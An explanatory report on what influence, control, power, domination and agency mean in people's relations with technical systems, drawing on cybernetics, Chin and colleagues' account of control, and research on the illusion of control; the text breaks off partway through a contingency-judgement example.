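# Control, power and agency in people's relations with technical systems

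## What do influence, control, power, domination and agency mean?

The words influence, control, power, domination and agency describe relations among people, the technical systems they use, and the companies and public bodies that build or regulate those systems. Political philosophers have argued about power for centuries, mostly with rulers and subjects in mind. In the twentieth century, engineers gave "control" a technical meaning. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI, the study of how people use computers) now apply all of these words to phones, apps and artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

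People tend to mix up these words in everyday speech. They say that they control a feed or a chatbot when they can only influence it, and they seldom ask what the firm behind it can do to them. This confusion has practical consequences. A law that grants people "control" of a feed may give them little more than a button, and someone who merely influences a system cannot promise anyone else what it will do.

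### A user, a company and a regulator

Imagine a person who opens a video app every evening. The company behind the app runs a program that selects and orders the videos, and a public regulator oversees the company. Of the videos in her feed, 40% are about sports betting, which she would rather not see. Each video has a "not interested" button. She presses it, and over the next week the share falls to 36%. Further presses change nothing. (All of these figures are inventions, chosen to keep the example simple.)

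She has influence on the feed because her press reduced the number of betting videos by four in every hundred. She does not control it, at least if she wants few such videos, because nothing she can do in the app will achieve that. The company has power over her because its ranking affects what she watches and what she can easily find. Whether it also dominates her depends on who can check that power. The percentages don't show whether the regulator can inspect the ranking and order a change, or whether she can easily leave for another app.

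### Influence and control

To influence a system or a person is to affect what they do, whether or not the result is the one wanted. Nearly everyone who interacts with a system influences it. A person controls a system or situation when she can also set a goal for it and reliably achieve that goal, correcting for disturbances along the way.

This definition stays close to the one that Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, propose. For them, being in control means being able to choose realistic goals, ones that would not come about anyway, and to reach them reliably. Both qualifications matter. Nobody controls the sunrise, which comes whatever anyone does, and a person who wins the lottery once did not control the draw. In the video app, the user does control the volume. She chooses a level, hears whether the sound is right, and turns it down when a loud clip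 comes on. With the feed she can choose a goal and see how far off it is, but she has no means of closing the gap. (What control demands of the person, and what it demands of the system, needs a fuller answer than this.)

Even a small effect could give her control if it accumulated or if it were all she wanted. If every press cut the remaining share by a tenth and the cut lasted, twenty presses would bring the share from 40% to below 5%, and anyone patient enough to keep pressing would have control. If she only wanted a slightly cleaner feed and the share fell to 36% every time, the button would work for her purpose. Control is always relative to a goal and, as Chin and colleagues stress, to the person or group whose goal it is.

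The invented button resembles YouTube's "Not interested" button, whose measured effect varies a good deal between studies. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?*, which drew on data from 22,722 volunteers, found that pressing it prevented only 11% of bad recommendations, meaning videos similar to one that the person had already rejected. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) found that it removed 88% of unwanted recommendations from the homepage on average. That study used automated accounts that pressed the button repeatedly, and it counted recommendations across a whole topic. It also found that the button had little effect on the recommendations that appear while a video plays. Because the two studies measured different things, their results do not flatly conflict. They suggest that a person might come close to controlling one page of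 a site while barely influencing another.

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok with automated accounts that had identical viewing histories. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". An effect of that size looks like control, but in some later runs the topic became more common again once an account stopped pressing the button and went back to watching such videos. That may satisfy a person who wants her feed to track her current tastes, but perhaps not someone who is trying to give up betting clips and has a lapse. Kaplan and colleagues also caution that an audit can detect a change that still falls short of what users expect.

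### Power to and power over

"Power to" is the ability to bring about outcomes, while "power over" is the ability to affect what another person does, wants or can choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) cites Thomas Hobbes for the first idea. In the seventeenth century, he described power as a person's present means to some future good. For the second, it cites the sociologist Max Weber and the political scientist Robert Dahl. For Dahl, people have power over someone to the extent that they can make her act differently from how she would have acted without them. Some theorists treat "power over" as one kind of "power to", the ability to impose one's will on others, while other theorists think the two are different concepts.

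The user has the power to publish a video. She has no power to change the ranking rules, though a complaint from her might influence the engineers who write them. The company can compress her video into a smaller file, which is only a "power to" because it doesn't change anyone's choices. It can also place her video first or four-hundredth in a million feeds, which is "power over" her and the people who might have watched.

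Power over a person is weaker than control of that person. A video company can make a user more likely to watch one more clip, but she can still put the phone down. But the company may be able to control the average viewing time of a large number of users. If it aims for an average of fifty minutes a day, measures the result and adjusts how it ranks clips until the average stays there, it controls the average without controlling any particular user.

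### Capacity, exercise and domination

Power and control are both capacities, which someone can have without using them. The political theorist Steven Lukes, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, came to describe power as "a potentiality that may never be actualized". Earlier definitions, including his own, had tied power to its actual exercise. If the company behind the app has never removed the "not interested" button but could do so tonight, it already has power over the user in this respect under the definition used here, whereas under a definition that requires exercise it would have that power only once it acted.

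A company may be able to do something it has never done, and an organisation chart or a clause in a statute is not enough to show that somebody has a power. A power that has been used usually leaves evidence, such as a deleted account. To establish that someone has a power they have not used, an investigator has to work from technical permissions, contracts and comparable cases, and the conclusion will often be less certain.

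Domination, as used here, also depends on capacity. A person is dominated when she is subject to another's unchecked power to interfere in her choices, even if the other never uses it. Suppose someone earns her living from videos on the app. The company can close her account at will; she has no appeal, no regulator will act, and her audience would not follow her elsewhere. Even if the company leaves her alone for ten years, it dominates her throughout. If an independent tribunal could quickly restore her account and penalise the company for closing it without cause, the company would still have power over her, but others could check that power, even though her feed might look the same.

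This idea of domination comes from neorepublicanism, a school of political thought associated with Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) presents the school's standard case, a slaveholder who could interfere with the people he enslaves but chooses not to. They remain unfree because he could change his mind. How strong a check on power must be to end domination is a question for Pettit's detailed theory.

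Theorists disagree about whether a robber who points a gun at a stranger in a park dominates the victim. Many neorepublicans, including Pettit, are inclined to say so, since the victim is at the robber's mercy. In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Gädeke (2020) replies that they look only at the encounter between two people and miss the structural side of domination. Most theorists consider domination unjust, and some include injustice in its definition. The working definition leaves injustice out, so that one can first establish who is able to check the company and then argue about whether the company wrongs anyone.

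### Agency, autonomy and authority

Agency is the capacity to form aims and act on them. The user exercises it when she opens the app to learn how to bake bread and types in a search. If she later falls asleep with the phone in her hand and the program counts another hour of clips as watched, those clips affect tomorrow's feed, so she has influenced it without acting on any aim. Philosophers use the word slightly differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and uses "agency" only for the exercise of that capacity. Here the word means the capacity itself, so a person still has agency while she is asleep.

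Autonomy means governing one's choices by aims and reasons that are one's own. It differs from agency, as the origins of the two words show. Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023) point out in *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* that "autonomy" joins the Greek for "self" and "law", while "agency" comes from a Latin verb for setting in motion or doing. If the user decides that betting clips are bad for her and sets her phone to lock the app after twenty minutes, she acts autonomously in narrowing her own options. Suppose instead that months of the feed have given her a taste for betting clips that she wishes she did not have, and she searches for them and finds them. She clearly has agency, since she forms an aim and acts on it, but it is much less clear that she is governing herself.

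Authority is the recognised right to give orders or make decisions, and it does not guarantee that the orders take effect. A regulator has authority over a company if the law entitles it to demand an audit, and it keeps that authority even if the company stalls for three years and no audit takes place. A person can also have power without authority. For example, a former engineer whose password still works could lower the ranking of betting videos for every user of an app, changing millions of people's feeds without any right to do so.

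### Being in control and feeling in control

A person can feel that she controls something and be wrong. The term "sense of agency" covers the most basic form of this experience, the feeling of being the one who causes an action and its effects. Suppose that the football season ends in the week when the user presses her button, and that betting videos become rarer in everyone's feed. She sees the change, remembers the press and credits herself with the whole fall. Her feeling is real, but it is poor evidence about the button. (Why people make this sort of error is a separate question, with its own experiments.)

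People can also underestimate the influence they have. In a survey by Liu and colleagues, 44% of participants did not know that YouTube's "Not interested" button existed, so they had a means of influence without being aware of it. The 2,757 people Mozilla surveyed were closer to the truth. They felt that YouTube's buttons did not change their recommendations at all, which was only a slight underestimate, since the audit found a meagre effect.

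Bennett and colleagues found the same division in research on interfaces, where some studies address people's experience of agency and others address what people can materially bring about. A questionnaire can measure the experience, but finding out whether people have control requires changing an input and seeing what the system does.

### Why the words get mixed

Several professions use "control" as a technical term but mean different things by it. Chin and colleagues survey military, managerial, psychological, engineering and sociological uses. In political theory, Pettit (2013) holds in *Democratic control* that people control a state insofar as they have a suitable kind of influence that pushes it in a direction they find acceptable. The table applies each use to the video app.

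| Field | What "control" means there | Who has control in the video app, on that meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Military | A commander's authority over part of the activities of subordinate organisations | The executive whose orders the ranking team must follow |
| Management | The process by which managers ensure that staff carry out the intended strategy | The managers who check that engineers build the ranking the company planned |
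| Psychology | Actual control, belief in one's control and the experience of control, as separate things | The user may have the belief without the fact |
| Cybernetics and engineering | The use of feedback or inputs to keep a system's behaviour on target | Whoever tunes the ranking program, if viewing time stays on target |
| Political theory (Pettit) | Influence that pushes a state in a direction its people find acceptable | Citizens, if they can steer the state's regulation of the app in this way |
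| Some social systems theory | Close to an illusion, since outsiders can disturb a social system but never command it | Nobody |

"The ranking is under human control" can therefore be true for a system's engineers and false for its users. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, worried about machines that escape their designers' control, and often illustrated the danger with fables such as "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an essay on rival ideas of human control over machines, notes that this fable takes the designer's point of view rather than the user's. It compares the fable with the story of Jessica, a teenager whose old, compromised laptop records her without her knowledge. No machine has rebelled in her case, but the security field grew up around armies and large organisations, and its tools were too complicated for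 someone without money or time.

Bennett and colleagues reviewed 161 HCI papers spanning 32 years and found that researchers often used "agency" and "autonomy" interchangeably and seldom gave a specific definition of either. In *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025) distinguish agency, which primarily concerns starting an action intentionally, from control, which is the operational means of carrying it out. By that definition the "not interested" button is a control whatever happens to the feed afterwards, though by the definitions used here, pressing it may be no more than influence. Even in a careful audit, Kaplan and colleagues describe user agency in one place as the ability to control what one sees and in another as the ability to influence it. YouTube's help centre, which Fortune (2022) quoted in its report on the Mozilla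 audit, used the weaker verb, listing "several ways to influence these recommendations".

Many theorists regard power as an essentially contested concept, one whose meaning people will keep disputing however carefully they argue. One explanation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that scholars study power for different purposes and need different conceptual tools. Another, from Lukes, is that relations of power shape people's ideas about power. For example, a company that labels a row of weak buttons "your controls" has a stake in what its users take the word to mean. The working definitions given here keep each word to one meaning from case to case, and a theorist with another purpose could reasonably define the words differently.

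## What must be true before someone controls a technical system?

People can cause things they do not control. The user of the video app reduced the share of betting clips in her feed but could not get the feed she wanted. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, a lecture on free will, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2019) said that causing something is different from controlling it, and used ballistic trajectories and remote control as examples.

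Nobody can steer a bullet once it has left the gun. The shooter causes it to land where it does, but she can't correct its path if a gust pushes it sideways. If the same gust pushes a remote-controlled drone to the left, its pilot can see the drift on her screen and steer it right. In a deterministic world, earlier events would fix both paths, but only the drone would have a pilot who could bring it back on course. This difference mattered to Dennett because he understood free will as an ability to control oneself, which people could have whether or not determinism is true.

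On a still day, a good marksman can choose any of several targets and hit it nearly every time, and if her first shot lands low, she aims the next one higher. She largely controls which target she hits, even though she can't control a bullet in flight. Whether someone is in control therefore depends on the situation and the period of time considered.

### The feedback loop

The pilot's watching and steering form a feedback loop, in which the result of one action guides the next. A household thermostat works the same way. Suppose someone sets it to 20°C. It measures the room at 18°C, compares this with the setting, and switches on the boiler because the room is too cold. It keeps measuring, and switches the boiler off when the room reaches 20°C. Chin and colleagues call these steps sensing, decision-making and intervention. The steps have to repeat because disturbances, such as a cold night,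 an open window or a dozen guests, keep pushing the temperature away from the setting.

A timer, by contrast, runs the boiler from six until eight whatever the temperature. It affects the room every evening, and on an average evening the room may reach 20°C, but the room will be stuffy in a mild week and cold in a hard frost.

A loop can fail at any step. A thermometer above a radiator reads too high, so the boiler stops early, and a boiler without fuel produces no heat even if the reading is accurate. The decision step also needs a good enough model of the thing it acts on, a requirement that Chin and colleagues take from a theorem in cybernetics. If the radiators need half an hour to warm up, a thermostat whose model leaves out the delay will keep the boiler on too long. The video-app user has a similar problem because her presses take effect over a week, and the company may adjust the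 ranking for its own reasons during that time. Even a patient user would struggle to learn which of her actions worked.

A controller can also respond to a disturbance before feedback shows its effect. A heating system with an outdoor sensor can start the boiler when a frost arrives, before the room has cooled. The psychiatrist Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) gives the example of a mouse that reacts to the threat of a cat and reaches its hole before the claws strike. This kind of control depends heavily on the model, however. If the heating engineer underestimated how quickly the walls lose heat, and the room has no thermometer, the room will stay cold and the system will not correct the error. A controller therefore needs information about the disturbances or their results, and in practice usually needs both.

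Two loops can also work against each other. A contributor to the AI Alignment Forum, tsvibt (2022), imagines someone turning on an air conditioner in a room whose thermostat is set to 90°F (32°C). The air conditioner barely changes the temperature, but it makes the furnace work noticeably harder. Anyone who judged the person's control by the furnace's reaction would greatly overestimate it. A ranking program could similarly cancel the effect of the user's button if it replaced every betting clip she rejected with one from another channel. Her presses might change hundreds of individual recommendations without changing the share of betting clips.

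Ashby distinguished regulation from control. A regulator holds an outcome at a target despite disturbances, while a controller chooses the target. If the regulator is perfect, whatever the controller chooses will come about, so control can depend on regulation. But good regulation does not put any particular person in control. For example, a thermostat may keep a room at exactly 20°C, but a tenant whose landlord has locked it cannot choose the temperature.

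### Enough responses for the disturbances

A drone pilot with a lever for direction but none for height can see the drone sinking but can't stop it, because her control loop lacks a response she needs. Ashby made this idea exact by describing regulation as a game between two players, D (for disturbance) and R (for regulator). D picks a row of the table below. R sees the choice and picks a column, and the letter where the row and column meet is the outcome.

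| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

If R wants the outcome *a*, she can always get it by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. She can also force *b* or *c*, so in Ashby's terms she has complete control of the outcome. If α were her only move, D's choice would determine the outcome, and D would have control.

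Ashby's law of requisite variety generalises this game. "Variety" means the number of distinguishable possibilities. The law assumes that different disturbances give different outcomes under the same response, so no letter appears twice in a column of the table. If there are *r* possible disturbances and *c* possible responses, then even the best strategy leaves at least *r*/*c* different outcomes.

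Suppose there are eight disturbances and two responses. R must then use at least one of the responses for four or more disturbances. By the assumption, those disturbances lead to different outcomes, so at least four outcomes remain possible. With four responses the minimum falls to two, and R needs at least eight to get the same outcome every time. Eight may still not be enough, since for each disturbance one of the eight has to produce the outcome she wants.

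The law is neater in logarithms. One bit distinguishes two possibilities, and every further bit doubles the number, so eight disturbances make 3 bits and two responses make 1 bit. Division turns into subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

In the example the right-hand side is 3 − 1 = 2 bits, or four outcomes.

How much variety a person needs depends on her goal, because she will usually accept more than one outcome. If the four outcomes that remain are room temperatures of 19, 20, 21 and 22°C, and she is comfortable at all of them, two responses could be enough.

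The assumption about different outcomes often fails, which makes the task easier. Ashby therefore gave a more general version, in which the minimum drops by a further log *k* if each outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column. With eight disturbances, two responses and *k* = 2, at least two outcomes remain instead of four. In a house with thick walls, for example, many different nights produce the same indoor temperature before anyone touches the heating.

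In *The Law of Requisite Variety*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and Joslyn call this effect buffering. They warn that, contrary to a popular version of the law, a controller does not always need at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. A bacterium, for example, has to find food and avoid poisons with only two actions, speeding up or slowing down its random movements, yet it normally copes with a complicated environment. So the law alone does not prove that a person with few options cannot control a complex system. One would also have to show that the system does not absorb most of the disturbances by itself.

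Ashby also offered a way to judge a regulator without opening it up. If a buyer tests two water baths for a day under similar disturbances, the better bath is the one whose temperature record doesn't show what happened around it. By the same test, if the user of the video app controlled the share of betting clips, nobody could tell from that share whether a football tournament was on.

Ashby's law can also be stated in terms of information. A regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity to carry messages. In one of Ashby's exercises, a ship's officer can signal one of nine speeds to the engine room every five seconds and choose one of fifty rudder positions every second, a total of about 6.3 bits per second. This is normally enough to regulate the ship fully, so Ashby invites the reader to infer that the disturbances that threaten it, such as gusts, traffic and shoals, do not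 normally exceed that rate.

More provocatively, Ashby applied the law to dictators. He wrote that Hitler's control over Germany, commonly described as total, amounted in terms of regulation to "just 1 man-power, and no more". He left this claim for future testing. If it is even roughly right, a dictator may be able to have any citizen arrested but still be unable to follow, let alone correct, most of what citizens do. To regulate more, he needs officials to watch and respond for him, and his control then depends a good deal on what they want.

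### Influence without a goal

Ashby's law starts from the disturbances and asks how many responses a regulator needs. A later measure, called empowerment, starts from the actions and asks how much difference they can make. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as "how much control or influence" an agent has, in the phrase that *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) quotes from them. The measure treats the link between what an agent does and what it later observes as a communication channel, like a telephone line. The agent's actions are the message sent and its later observation is the message received. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

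Empowerment = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Oₙ)

A₁ to Aₙ are the agent's next *n* actions, and Oₙ is what it observes straight after them. I is mutual information, the number of bits that the observation reveals about the actions. The maximum is over all the probability distributions the agent could use to choose its actions. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that empowerment is zero if the actions have no effect. An agent that can reliably bring about any one of N distinguishable states has log₂ N bits of empowerment.

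Suppose the video app adds a switch with two positions, one that always produces a feed about sports betting and one that always produces a feed about casinos. The switch gives the user 1 bit of empowerment, the maximum for a two-way switch. If she dislikes both feeds, it serves none of her goals. If the casino feed is replaced with one about baking, which she loves, she can get what she wants, but her empowerment is still 1 bit. Empowerment measures how many distinguishable results she can choose among, whether or not she wants any of them.

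The capacity also doesn't depend on whether she knows how to use the switch. If the labels were reversed, so that "baking" always brought up betting, the capacity would still be 1 bit, because an observer could still work out the position of the switch from the feed. It would fall to about half a bit if the switch randomly gave the wrong feed 11% of the time. The capacity doesn't depend on whether anyone uses the switch, either. *Empowerment* (2013) points out that the probabilities that achieve the maximum don't describe how the agent behaves. A user who has never noticed the switch has as much empowerment as one who flips it daily, so the measure would not detect the problem faced by people in Liu and colleagues' survey who did not know that YouTube's button existed.

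The 2005 version is also limited by being "open-loop", meaning that the agent fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance. Suppose the app rewires the switch at random each evening and shows the wiring on a small lamp, which goes out before the feed appears. Someone who must decide before seeing the lamp has zero bits, since her choice doesn't help predict which feed she will get. If she can look first, she can select either feed, and she has 1 bit on a closed-loop version of the measure. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a closed-loop version because people observe the state of things as they act.

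That paper discusses empowerment under the heading "Potential Influence", while *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* calls it a measure of potential control. Under this report's definitions, "potential influence" is the better description. Empowerment is still useful for ruling control out. For example, a user who might want any of eight different feeds needs 3 bits to pick one reliably, so a single two-way switch isn't enough, however it is labelled.

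### Four conditions

In his book, Ashby assumes that outside considerations have already settled which outcomes are acceptable, and that the remaining problem is to keep to them. Chin and colleagues, by contrast, count the choice of goal as part of control. They call whoever sets the goal an "entity", which may be a person, a company or a loose community, and they call the means it uses to achieve the goal its "system". A thermostat is part of such a system but sets no goals, so on their account the person at the dial is in control.

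They hold that control has four conditions, which they illustrate with a delivery company, among other cases. The company must be able to set and reset its goals. If snow closes a road, it may have to send a load by other means, or cancel the delivery if the alternatives cost too much. It also needs a working control loop, so that someone learns of the closed road in time to act.

The third condition is requisite variety, which they take from Ashby and extend. A boiler too weak for a blizzard lacks variety, and so does a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year, however strong the boiler. They also distinguish what a system can do (its intrinsic variety) from what it will actually do (its effective variety). Control depends on effective variety. If an installer has limited a powerful boiler to less than full strength, the household may freeze even though the boiler could have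 kept it warm. An emergency button that staff are afraid to press would also lack effective variety.

The fourth condition is goal alignment, which matters whenever parts of a system have goals of their own. Two goals are aligned if pursuing one helps to achieve the other, misaligned if it jeopardizes the other, and irrelevant if it does neither. The company needs its drivers to want to arrive on time, or at least to act as if they do. A driver's goal of learning the guitar in the evenings is irrelevant to the company's goals.

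Alignment and variety often conflict. A company that dictates every turn of the route makes its drivers follow the plan, but it also stops them from driving around an accident. Chin and colleagues connect this conflict to the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's control paradox, in which keeping control of a large goal may require giving up control of smaller ones. For example, a shepherd with a dog can move the flock where she wants without controlling each sheep.

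The conditions help explain why the user of the video app lacks control. Her variety is too small, and alignment may be missing too. If the company tunes the ranking to maximise viewing time, and betting clips keep her watching, the company's goal for the ranking is incompatible with hers. A stronger button would give her enough variety, but it might not work for long while the goals remain incompatible.

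Chin and colleagues say that the conditions overlap. When part of a system keeps making poor decisions, one observer may blame the loop and another may say that the part has the wrong goal. They also don't specify how reliably an entity must achieve its goals, leaving that to whoever sets the goal and to the context. A 95% success rate might be acceptable for an office printer and alarming for a ventilator. This is sensible, but two people can then agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether anyone is in control, until they say what failure rate they would accept.

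### Degrees and dimensions

In a 2022 account that Chin and colleagues contrast with their own, the philosopher Sven Nyholm treats control as something people can have more or less of, in several respects. It can be direct, as when a driver turns the wheel, or indirect, as when a passenger tells a chauffeur where to go. It can also be more or less robust. A skilled driver keeps control of the car in rain and when tired, while a novice may keep it only when rested and on a dry road.

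Nyholm then lists five dimensions of control: how well the system matches a person's values, wishes or instructions, how well she understands it, whether she can monitor it, how precisely and easily she can intervene, and whether she can change or stop it. Someone who had all five in full, across a wide range of circumstances, would have the most control possible. More often, different people have different parts of it. In the video app, the engineers understand the ranking and can change it, the user can monitor her own feed and close the app, and the regulator may be able to order a change without understanding the code. We can usually say what each of them can do, though there may be no good answer to which of them "really" has control.

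The list is more useful for judging how much control someone has than for identifying the minimum that control requires. A person can control the temperature of her home without knowing how a thermostat works, though she will be less able to cope when it breaks. Match is the most doubtful dimension, because it can come about by luck. A company's ranking might happen to give a user exactly the baking videos she loves, but if she took up astronomy tomorrow and the feed stayed the same, she would discover that she had never controlled it. Control depends on whether the match would survive a change in what she wants. Chin and colleagues reach a similar result by excluding goals that are a foregone conclusion, since the user has nothing to achieve if her feed would have been full of baking whatever she did.

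### Control of what?

Chin and colleagues deliberately describe control without naming an object, although people usually say that someone controls something, such as a feed, a room or a drone. They argue that talking about a controller and a thing controlled hides the setting of goals and assumes a one-sided relation that may not exist. For example, a teacher who wants a class to learn the curriculum is herself part of the system that achieves this goal. Controlling an object also may not get people what they care about, as when a farmer has a splendid harvest but stays hungry because he cannot cook.

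Control can resemble "power to" when it has no object, but it also requires the ability to choose a goal and the means to keep to it despite disturbances. A person with a match in a dry forest has the power to start a fire that burns a thousand hectares, but she cannot choose whether it burns a thousand hectares or ten, or correct its course when the wind turns.

The missing object causes more trouble when several people's claims are at stake. Suppose the user of the video app gives up on the button, deletes the app and reads a novel instead. She wanted an evening without betting clips and can reliably have one, so on this definition she is in control of that goal. The feed stays the same for everyone who still uses it. A company could cite her case as proof that "users are in control", even though she controls only her own evening and not the feed. Chin and colleagues can address this because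 they distinguish being in control in general from being in control of a particular goal. If we include the object in the goal ("fewer than 5% of the clips in this feed are about betting"), we can ask whether the user has any system that would reliably achieve it. She does not, so their definition, used this way, distinguishes control from a general ability to get by.

They say that an entity is in control if it sets only plausible goals and has systems that can reliably achieve them. This general notion has another awkward consequence, which is that a user who stops hoping for a better feed and aims only to adjust the volume would gain control by wanting less. The paper partly answers this by counting the loss of the ability to set goals in some domain as a partial loss of control. But someone who drops a goal because she has lost interest looks the same from the outside as someone who drops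 it because she has learned that trying is useless. To tell them apart, one has to ask whose reasons moved them, which is a question about autonomy as much as control.

### Can anyone control a social system?

A more radical objection is that much of this talk rests on an illusion. Chin and colleagues report that Watson and Brezovec (2025) build on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who saw societies as systems that continually reproduce themselves by their own rules. On this view, outsiders cannot instruct such a system. They can only "perturb" it, and its own workings determine what happens next. Watson and Brezovec apply this to politics and public debate, where they think the fantasy of control is collapsing. They recommend "attunement", which means intervening in ways that fit the system's own logic.

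Chin and colleagues agree with Watson and Brezovec that social life defies rigid command, and that a delivery company cannot operate its drivers like levers. But the company can offer a bonus for punctual deliveries and see whether more parcels arrive on time. Watson and Brezovec recommend observing how a system works and shaping the conditions under which it operates, which Chin and colleagues consider very close to indirect control. On that view, the two sides differ mainly in emphasis, with Watson and Brezovec stressing the limits on what outsiders can do and Chin and colleagues stressing the capacity that remains. Chin and colleagues add that without a word for control, we cannot distinguish people who can steer a system towards their goals from people who cannot.

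The reply rebuts the claim that control of social systems is impossible in principle, but it does not show that anyone controls a given one. Observing a system and setting incentives is no evidence of controlling it. Control depends on how the system responds when the interventions change. A city might raise its congestion charge, count the cars and adjust the charge until traffic falls to the level it wanted. If traffic stays at that level through a fuel shortage and a rail strike, the city controls its volume. If drivers respond to each new charge in ways no planner foresaw, the city is only perturbing the traffic, as Watson and Brezovec would say.

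## Why do people think they control systems they only influence?

To find out whether a button controls her feed, a person would have to press it in some weeks but not in others and compare the results. Few people would go to that trouble. They judge their control from the evidence at hand, such as whether they had a choice, made an effort and got the result they hoped for, and this evidence can mislead them. Psychologists call the tendency to overestimate one's control the "illusion of control". Much of the early research used games of chance, where the experimenter can be sure that the player has no control.

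### Langer's lottery tickets

In *The Illusion of Control*, the psychologist Ellen Langer (1975) named the illusion and defined it as an expectation of personal success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". She suspected that people carry habits from games of skill into games of chance. A tennis player has good reason to feel more confident if she chose her own racket, knows the court, has practised all week or faces a nervous opponent. Langer added the same four features (choice, familiarity, involvement and competition) to games where they could not affect the outcome. In one study, people cut cards against an opponent who acted either confident or nervous.

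*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) gives the figures for Langer's best-known experiment. Office workers could buy a $1 lottery ticket, which was a card with a football player's picture on it. The experimenter let 27 of them choose their own card and handed a matching card to each of 26 others. Shortly before the draw, the experimenter asked each person to name a price for selling the ticket back. The choosers wanted $8.67 on average and the others wanted $1.96.

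In another of Langer's experiments, some people learned the three numbers on their ticket over several days, while others learned all three at once. On the day of the draw, everyone could swap their ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Those who had learned their numbers over several days were more confident that their ticket would win, and 64% of them kept it, compared with 32% of the others. This result is more troubling than the asking prices because the people who kept their tickets turned down a better chance of winning.

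Langer and Roth added in a companion paper that an early run of successes can strengthen the impression of control. Makers of gambling machines use such cues. Clark and Wohl describe a "stopper" button that lets the player brake the reels of a slot machine. The machine determines the result when the reels start to spin, so the button can't affect it, yet many gamblers who win after pressing the stopper feel strongly that they caused the win.

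### Does having a choice cause the illusion?

A high asking price for a lottery ticket is weak evidence that the seller expects it to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2020), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, point out that Langer's choosers may have liked the player on their card, or dreaded selling a ticket and then seeing it win. They ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, and registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. In the first nine, people either picked or were given lottery numbers, colours on a roulette wheel or identical-looking chocolates. Compared with the people who were given theirs, the choosers did not feel more likely to win, bet more money or expect a tastier chocolate.

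These measures were sensitive enough to detect real control. In a later experiment, each participant had 50 cents to bet on one of six numbers. When every number had a 35% chance of winning, choosers and non-choosers both bet 18 cents on average. When the chances ranged from 10% to 60%, so choosing could improve the odds, choosers bet 25 cents and non-choosers bet 20.

Klusowski and colleagues found something like Langer's effect when they asked people to put a percentage on their chances. With a $1 prize in one of three boxes, people who chose a box gave it a 35.6% chance of winning on average, while people who were given a box put its chance at 32.1%. But a gap like this can arise even if choosing a box doesn't change anyone's estimate of its chances. Suppose 80 in every 100 people think the boxes are equally likely to win, while the other 20 each give a favourite box a 50% chance and the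 other two 25% each. If people can choose, those 20 take their favourites, and the average estimate for one's own box is 36.7%, compared with 33.3% if a computer hands out the boxes at random.

To test this explanation, Klusowski and colleagues asked some people to estimate each box's chance before they had a box. A quarter or more already thought the chances were unequal, although the instructions gave all three boxes the same chance, and people who had chosen a box did not rate their favourite any higher. Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 people. Of those who had chosen a box, 22.0% gave unequal estimates, compared with 22.2% of those who had received one and 20.7% of those who did not yet have one. People who agreed with statements such as "horoscopes are right too often for it to be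 a coincidence" were more likely to give unequal estimates, as were people with more severe gambling problems.

Robert Ladouceur's group in Quebec had already struggled to reproduce Langer's effects with coins and dice in the 1980s and 1990s, and a blog post, *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), cites four unsuccessful attempts that Kühberger and colleagues reported in 1995.

Clark and Wohl accept that the act of choosing changes very little, but they wonder whether Klusowski and colleagues have attacked a straw man. Real lottery players choose their children's birthdays because they already think those numbers are special, and Langer herself treated choice as one cue among several. When Ladouceur's group asked regular gamblers to think aloud as they played, most of the thoughts they voiced about the game were mistaken. Both sides can be right, because many people hold false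 beliefs about chance and express them when given a choice, but there is little evidence that having a choice creates those beliefs. A company that adds a menu of options to an app should not expect the menu alone to persuade people that they are in control.

Nobody can influence a fair lottery draw, but the user of a feed usually has some influence over it. She is more like a poker player, who may overestimate how much her skill affects the result. Clark and Wohl note that this mistake is not strictly an illusion, because the player does have some control and is wrong only about how much.

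### Buttons and lights

Psychologists study errors of degree with contingency judgements, in which people estimate how far one event depends on another. In a typical task, a person sits in front of a button and a light. In each round she either presses the button or leaves it alone, and sees whether the light comes on. At the end she rates how much control she had. The experimenter can compare her rating with the true contingency, which is

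ΔP = P(light | press) − P(light | no press)

The first term is the probability that the light comes on when she presses, and the second is the probability that it comes on when she doesn't. ΔP is 1 if the light always comes on when she presses and never when she doesn't, and 0 if pressing makes no difference.

Suppose that the light comes on in 75% of rounds whatever she does, and that she presses in 80 rounds out of 100.

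| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| She presses | 60 | 20 |
| She does not press | 15 | 5 |

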